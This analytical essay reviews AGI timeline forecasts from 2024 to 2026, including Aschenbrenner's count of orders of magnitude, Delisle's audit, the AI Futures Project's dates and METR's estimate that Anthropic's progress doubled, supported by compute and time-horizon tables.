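Other estimates for late 2025 and 2026 come from counting chips. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were sized for pretraining runs 10 to 25 times as large as GPT-4's, plus a comparable amount of RL. A later forum estimate puts the largest 2026 pretraining runs at 1.3e27 FLOP, close to the trend, assuming 200,000 H100 chips run for three months at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The same chips would perform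 half as many operations in the 16-bit arithmetic that was usual when GPT-4 was trained, so part of the growth comes from using less precise operations.

The hardware for such a run exists. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete that many in a month at 16-bit precision, and expected the number to more than double by the end of 2026. At 40 such runs a month, a run of 1.6e27 FLOP would take slightly less than two months. At Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier training compute, about fivefold a year, the record would rise from Grok 4's 5e26 to nearly 5e27 by December. A run that large would occupy the same site for almost six months, so it is much less likely.

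Compute spending has also kept pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, or 0.6 and 0.5 OOM. Those budgets also pay for experiments and for serving users, so we can't infer the size of any one run from them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Aschenbrenner's line crossed that level in July 2026.

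### What Google said about Gemini 4

Google has given some evidence that compute still drives its progress. According to FutureSearch, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in July 2026 that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on an internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development by AI.

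If that explanation is right, a company could still get ahead of its own trend in 2026 by using more compute, as a count of OOMs predicts. But Google did not say how much compute it added or at which stage, and a count of OOMs does not include organisational investment. A month later, DeepMind's new head instead attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). Such gains would count as algorithmic efficiency. Both explanations could be partly true, but the division between compute and algorithms remains unknown even for a company that has commented on it.

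### Delisle's audit

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle compared *Situational Awareness* with public data on each of its drivers and on the industrial growth needed to sustain them. He concluded that most of Aschenbrenner's numbers were holding up.

| Driver or indicator | Expected by mid-2025 | What Delisle found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3e26 FLOP (0.5 OOM a year) | 0.8 OOM below to 0.4 OOM above | Plausible |
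| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOM a year | about 0.55, range 0.2 to 0.8 | Roughly on track |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOM a year | about 0.56, range 0.2 to 0.9 | Reasonable, very uncertain |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100-class chips | 100,000 to 150,000 | Behind |
| AI investment | $300 billion in 2025 | about $320 billion from four companies, not all for AI | On track |
| AI chips | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million | On track |
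| Share of US electricity | about 3% | 2.3 to 2.9%, including planned supply | On track |
| AI revenue | $10 billion a year, doubling every six months | $13 billion at Microsoft, $10 billion at OpenAI | First target met, growth too slow |

Whether training compute falls above or below the line depends on the model. Delisle put Grok 3 at about 0.4 OOM above the line, Claude Opus 4 at 0.24 below and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth at 0.76 below. He suggested that counting overheads such as communication between chips might bring Behemoth back to the line. That correction is doubtful, because moving data takes time but adds no arithmetic operations, and he did not apply it to GPT-4.

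The verdict on GPT-4.5 depends on which compute estimate is used. Epoch AI's older table lists 6.4e25 FLOP, which puts the model half an OOM below the line. An estimate of ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute puts it almost exactly on the line, and the highest published estimate, 6e26 FLOP, puts it half an OOM above. Epoch AI inferred its figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, because they gain from extra compute at inference. Delisle therefore left out OpenAI's o-series, and he also omitted Gemini 2.5 Pro for lack of a reliable estimate.

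His algorithmic estimate spreads the gains over the wrong period, which matters for the total. His cautious estimate multiplies gains of 1.5 times from optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters), 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs and 1.2 times from better data, for about 3.5 times in all. His optimistic estimate is about 10 times. He spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but 27 months had passed. Over 27 months, they come to between 0.25 and 0.46 OOM a year, which is below half an OOM even in the optimistic case.

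The inputs may also overstate progress. GPT-4 was reportedly already a mixture of experts, which would make that design part of the baseline rather than a later improvement. A reader also objected that many optimisers appear with claims of large savings, but few are adopted in big training runs.

Delisle's evidence is weakest on unhobbling. He tested it against half an OOM a year, although Aschenbrenner gave it no number in his sum, and Delisle acknowledged that converting these gains into compute was "heuristic and unrigorous". One of his examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on a mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. He described this as a 4.5-fold jump, but because accuracy levels off near 100%, a score 4.5 times as high could correspond to far more or far less than 4.5 times as much effective compute.

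Delisle's verdict that all the chip-supply targets were met doesn't follow from the data either. Aschenbrenner's path implied that AI chips would take up a mid-teens percentage of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, but Delisle calculated 6 to 7%.

The cluster that lagged in 2025 has since caught up considerably. Aschenbrenner expected a site with about a million H100-class chips and 1 gigawatt of power in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts. That is 0.15 OOM less computing power than he expected and slightly more electricity, though the site might not use all its chips for one training run.

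### The narrow total

The narrow count covers the two drivers to which Aschenbrenner gave numbers. For pretraining compute, the low entry is 1.3 OOMs above GPT-4, based on Grok 3. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 3's training compute "high-precision", and that figure includes little RL, unlike the one for Grok 4. The high entry of 1.9 OOMs assumes that some company has kept to the trend and trained a model with 1.6e27 FLOP.

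The narrow count of algorithmic progress must exclude reasoning, because the broad count adds it separately. Estimates limited to pretraining are 2.1 times a year without better data and about 3 times with it, or 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs over 3.75 years.

Both rates are extrapolations, because almost everything since GPT-4 falls outside the data behind them. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a researcher behind one of the two measurements points out that both cover innovations only up to the first half of 2023. The higher rate's 95% interval, 0.25 to 0.8 OOM a year, is also much wider than the difference between the two rates, and would give 0.9 to 3 OOMs over the period.

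The narrow total is therefore 2.5 to 3.7 OOMs. The high end barely reaches Aschenbrenner's pace of one OOM a year, and the low end is more than a year behind it. At the average pace since March 2023, the narrow count would reach his best guess of 5 OOMs between spring 2028 and mid-2030, whereas he had expected it by the end of 2027.

Adding these two entries is also a problem because the low compute entry is xAI's, while the algorithmic entry describes progress across the field. Transformer reported that Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, and that some observers blamed weaker algorithms. If they are right, the sum describes a model that nobody had trained, with xAI's compute and other companies' methods.

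### Adding reinforcement learning and longer answers

The broad count leaves out the tenfold gain estimated for the first reasoning models because that figure combines the effects of RL and longer answers. One entry below covers what RL adds when answers stay the same length, and the other covers what longer answers add.

For RL, the most useful comparison is between o1 and o3, where about ten times as much RL saved half an OOM of inference at the same score. This measures the benefit at a fixed level of performance, so it does not include any gain from writing more. The amount of RL since o1 is largely a guess. If it rose from a hundredth of pretraining compute to parity, it grew by 2 OOMs, and a further tenfold increase would make it 3. Dividing the inference saved by the trade-off ratio converts it to pretraining:

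low: 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5 OOM

high: 3 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 OOMs

The low case uses the highest plausible ratio, 2, and the high case uses the lowest, 1.2.

For longer answers, the low case takes the roughly 30-fold increase in tokens of the first reasoning models, or 1.5 OOMs. Agents now use far more than that on long tasks, but the ratios have support only over the first 2 or 3 OOMs. The high case therefore stops at 3:

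low: 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 OOM

high: 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 OOMs

| Component, March 2023 to December 2026 | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1.3 | 1.9 | Low inferred from xAI's hardware, high assumed from the trend |
| Pretraining algorithms | 1.2 | 1.8 | Rates measured up to 2023, assumed since |
| Narrow total | 2.5 | 3.7 | |
| RL at equal answer length | 0.5 | 1.3 | Benefit inferred from o1 and o3, growth in RL assumed |
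| Longer answers | 0.8 | 2.5 | 30-fold increase measured, 1,000-fold assumed, ratios borrowed from other tasks |
| Broad total | 3.8 | 7.4 | |

The totals use unrounded entries. None of the four components was measured directly over the whole period. The best-supported numbers are Grok 3's compute and the token counts of early reasoning models, and the least supported is the growth in RL. o3 probably had better training data than o1, in which case the table overstates RL's contribution.

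The broad total applies only to work such as mathematics and programming. Where answers are hard to check, as in medical conversations, RL and longer answers add much less, so the total stays close to the narrow one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides an independent check. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Llama models gained 7 to 11 points per OOM of pretraining compute, depending on the generation, so a 40-point gain is equivalent to 3.6 to 5.7 OOMs. This suggests that the true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the broad range. However, the estimate depends on the Llama relation holding far beyond those models, and the index has its own bias towards tasks with checkable answers.

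### Whether the count can be tested

Critics have argued that no result can disprove a forecast if one of its drivers is unquantified. One early response to *Situational Awareness* cited the claim that GPT-4 had roughly the raw intelligence of a smart high-school student but could not fully apply it. If GPT-4 fails at something a student can do, a defender can say that the model is still "hobbled". The school labels then describe imaginary versions of the models without those limitations, so no test of the real models can show that the labels are wrong.

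The same critic thought the comparison had never been consistent. Unlike GPT-2, a preschooler can learn new skills and plan how to learn them. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers at the other end of the scale to have this ability, but the count of OOMs doesn't explain where it would come from.

Delisle undertook his audit because many critiques of Aschenbrenner's forecast had been qualitative. The forecast is testable because Aschenbrenner gave numbers and dates for training compute, clusters, investment, chips, electricity and revenue. Some of them turned out wrong. Revenue grew more slowly than he expected, and in 2025 the largest cluster was at most half the size he expected.

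But this answers only part of the criticism. Delisle himself noted that growth in infrastructure does not guarantee proportional growth in capabilities. The physical forecasts could all have come true while models stayed at the level of GPT-4, and a defender could then have blamed insufficient unhobbling. Instead, GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with only about half an OOM more training compute, and unhobbling can explain that too. In the table, the two rows that correspond most closely to unhobbling add between 1.3 and 3.8 OOMs, a range wide enough to fit very different outcomes after the fact.

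As part of the third driver, unhobbling, Aschenbrenner predicted that chatbots would become agents able to work on a project for weeks, and he listed failure to get there among the ways he could be wrong. Observers can check this prediction with tests of task length and real work, without converting anything into OOMs. The criticism therefore holds for unhobbling as a term in the sum, but not for the physical drivers or this prediction.

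### Why the broad total cannot support a date

To get a date from the broad total, a forecaster also needs a target on the same scale. Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs covered only physical compute and algorithms. He judged the gains from unhobbling to be roughly similar in size to those from the other drivers, so a comparable target might add half an OOM a year, or 2 OOMs in all, for a total of about 7. AI passed that total in September 2026 at the average pace in the high column, but would not pass it until early 2030 at the pace in the low column.

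That range of more than three years is too wide to distinguish AGI in 2027 from AGI at the end of the decade, even if the target of 5 OOMs is exact. The target was based on a comparison with schooling, and nobody has measured how many OOMs separate GPT-4 from an automated researcher. If the target is off by one OOM, the date would move by another six months in the high case and another year in the low case.

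If every company published the exact compute of its pretraining runs, the 3.6-OOM range would narrow by only about half an OOM. Nearly half of the range's width comes from the value of longer answers, which varies from task to task.

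## Whether the revised forecasts kept their dates

Forecasters can keep a date because the drivers behind it grew as expected, because something else made up for a shortfall in them, or because they now apply the date to an easier target. Only the first reason supports the method that produced the date. As of December 2026, no 2027 date has arrived, so the record consists of inputs, intermediate predictions and the forecasters' changes of mind.

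### Aschenbrenner's 2027

The two drivers Aschenbrenner quantified, physical compute and pretraining algorithms, are between roughly on schedule and more than a year behind. If 2027 is still plausible, that is largely because of reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers, which he expected to matter but left out of his total.

His target is a system that could fully automate the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That target has not become easier, and no company has such a system. Under a looser definition, such as beating PhD experts on exam questions, AGI would have arrived with o1 in 2024.

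AI revenue was the clearest miss, according to a March 2026 forum evaluation of his predictions. He had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure in the evaluation was $60 billion. One reader thought the error was small because the figure was within a factor of two of the prediction, with three months to go. If revenue had doubled every six months, as he predicted, $60 billion in March would have become about $85 billion by the end of June.

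Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of that evaluation from web searches, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The person who published it supplied the prompts and framing, then reworded one passage and added a section on China after readers objected. Its scores are therefore best treated as opinions, though readers can check the figures behind them. On a separate scorecard, one of those readers rated the pace of scaling, capital spending and the general path of capabilities as on track. The reader marked only one prediction wrong, that open models would fall far behind, because the best of them were only about three to six months behind. That gap affects who will have advanced AI more than when it will arrive. The scorecard listed AGI by 2027 as undecided, and it still is.

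### How the AI Futures Project left 2027 and returned to it

In April 2025, the simpler of the AI Futures Project's two methods gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder. Evidence against the fastest version of that forecast soon appeared. In August, GPT-5's time horizon was well below the faster curve. A reader on tdo's page also pointed out that the scenario called for a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark, by the end of that month, but the best score was about 75%.

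The group moved its dates later. By August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group says this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that they all now expected this milestone in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but the group wants companies and governments to slow it. If they did, a missed date would be little evidence of whether the forecast had been sound.

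The group therefore abandoned 2027 and later returned to it without lowering the target, a superhuman researcher that has to choose and interpret experiments as well as write code. The largest single reason for the return was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. No new total of training compute had a comparable effect.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

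The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes models the company has not released. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the headline figure overstate the true acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

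Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it, but he argues that unreleased internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check that claim. Among public models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell on Epoch AI's existing trend line in September, which gives no sign of a further acceleration.

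METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its reasons are mostly secret, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

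Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The company invited the review and decided how much of the evidence others could see. METR could state its main conclusions freely, so there is no sign that Anthropic wrote them, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

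### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If better algorithms cause all of the acceleration while compute grows at its old rate, then

speed-up in algorithmic progress = (a − s) / (1 − s)

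where a is the overall speed-up and s is the share of normal progress that comes from compute. At a = 2, the answer is 2.5 if compute normally supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. In Aschenbrenner's terms, progress would go from 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year to 2, with compute still adding half an OOM and algorithms adding 1.5 instead of 0.5.

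Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so progress grows with the square root of each. Tripling algorithmic progress without more experimental compute then takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this to METR's estimates, assuming that compute supplies half of normal progress and that AI causes all of the acceleration.

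| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 5 times | 25 times |

Because AI probably did not cause all of the acceleration, Cotra starts from a 2 to 3 times speed-up in algorithms, which corresponds to 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the labour figure to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about 12 times.

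The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because METR's range runs from 2.6 to 25 times and staff reports may be too high. But even the middle of the range, if right, would contradict the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' compute forecast that more research labour could not speed up progress without more chips.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. To meet the threshold, progress must reach twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. Growth in compute alone would not count. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence.

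### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's main estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

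| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
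| Exponential growth in staff reports of productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these six pieces of evidence depend on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, so an error in one source could move several dates together. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own software without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

The earliest date, the February median, needs the most caution because it comes from runs that the forecasters had given a less than 4% chance. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned that the post might contain errors.

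Some of these methods do not require the acceleration to increase further. Extending the recent pace in a straight line still gives 2027 because that pace is already faster than the historical one. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 were used and AI accounted for the same 80%, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.3, and the case for an earlier date would be much weaker.

Naam compares *AI 2027* with internal company data and calculates that the scenario's time horizons at an 80% success rate were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. The length of job that AI can reliably take over at those two companies is therefore far behind the scenario, even though AI's effect on research at Anthropic is ahead of it. These findings could both be true, since AI can save researchers a lot of time on short tasks without completing long projects alone. Google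 also found no significant acceleration of its own research, so the doubling may not describe the whole industry.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may not describe all of research. Newsroom America lists choosing a new research direction as work where RL is hard to apply, because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at this, and it is still unknown whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over.

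### The slowdowns that have not appeared

Several people who closely studied RL and inference compute expected progress to slow. Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that RL compute might catch up with the largest training runs within about a year and then grow much more slowly.

If RL compute had been the main cause of rapid progress and had caught up on schedule, progress should have slowed from about mid-2026. METR's November update still showed time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

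The warning of slower progress has not come true, but the compute argument behind it may still be right. The leading companies do not publish their RL compute, so nobody outside them can check whether its growth slowed as predicted. It may have slowed without an immediate effect on capabilities. Epoch AI had allowed for this, writing that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast. AI's own contribution to research may also have helped.

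Ord argued for longer timelines on similar grounds. He expected one or two more jumps from cheap RL, then slower progress as both RL and longer answers became too expensive. Overall progress had not slowed by November 2026. His estimate of the gains from RL compute could still be right even if his conclusion about timelines was wrong, because faster algorithmic progress could have made up for poor returns on RL. If so, forecasts of AGI around 2027 would still be viable, but because of a new source of progress. Testing this would require figures for both RL compute and algorithmic gains from the same models.

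The LessWrong post from early 2026 that put horizon growth at tenfold a year gave a more specific forecast. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. The post estimated that, even after the slowdown, horizons would stay about ten times as long as under the old trend because of the two years of unusually fast growth.

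No evidence so far supports the first part of this forecast, but the second part covers a year that has not begun. A recent slowdown would also be hard to detect. If the doubling time had changed from 3.5 months to 7 months in July 2026, the best model's horizon in November would be about two-thirds of what the old trend predicted. That difference is small compared with the 12-fold confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. After a full year, the horizon would be less than a third of the old trend's prediction, and the slowdown would be much easier to detect.

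METR gives a related reason for not fitting a curve that levels off. When it last updated its public measurements in May, it had seen no slowing in the growth of time horizons. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, rapid growth up to November does not rule out a slowdown soon afterwards.

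### Greenblatt's longer timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines when GPT-5 came out. He had thought that a large increase in RL might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

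Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought the faster pace might reflect a single jump with o3, and he expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, models would reach two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028 and one-month tasks at 80% reliability in 2029. After that, he thought it would probably take about two more years to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

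He gave only a 25% chance of one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because that would require the horizon to double every 96 days. METR's latest doubling time, about 110 days, is much closer to 96 than to 170. At that rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would grow to one month around March 2028. The calculation is rough because it combines an old measurement with a growth rate from newer tasks, but it suggests that his 25% was too low.

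Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how likely horizons were to grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, doubling about every 85 days on average. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that this would happen before AI reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability, counting only cases where growth sped up because doublings get easier as horizons grow. Greenblatt gave it 10 to 15%. The latest rate is between the one Greenblatt expected and the faster one, and does not settle the disagreement.

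The speed-up in research may be a bigger problem for Greenblatt's forecast. He thought automation might start to accelerate AI research substantially once horizons reached about a month. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Extending Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at METR's latest rate gives only about 60 hours at 50% reliability for October 2026. Yet METR's estimate for Anthropic already implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The LessWrong post had likewise predicted that companies' research would double in speed only with six-month horizons, in early 2028.

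If METR is right about Anthropic, both forecasts predicted too late a date for AI's effect on research, even though they used the best available trend in task length. Greenblatt's 15% probability of full automation by the start of 2029 could still prove reasonable, because speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's mistake was easier to detect. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

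The estimate for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, came out the following month. In March, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The table shows the doubling time needed to reach each figure, counting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time required |
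|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.3 months |
| January, median | 24 hours | 5.8 months |
| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.4 months |
| March guess | over 100 hours | under 3.1 months |

METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months would give 64 hours, well above her January range. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives about 95 hours, or about 40 to 520 hours across its confidence interval. Her January median therefore looks too low from either starting point, while the March guess could prove too low or too high.

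The answer depends on the type of task as much as on the date. Cotra thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, but her forecast was for the less precisely specified tasks in METR's set. She expected METR to have trouble building enough of those tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year, and by May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in their November update, but its title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".
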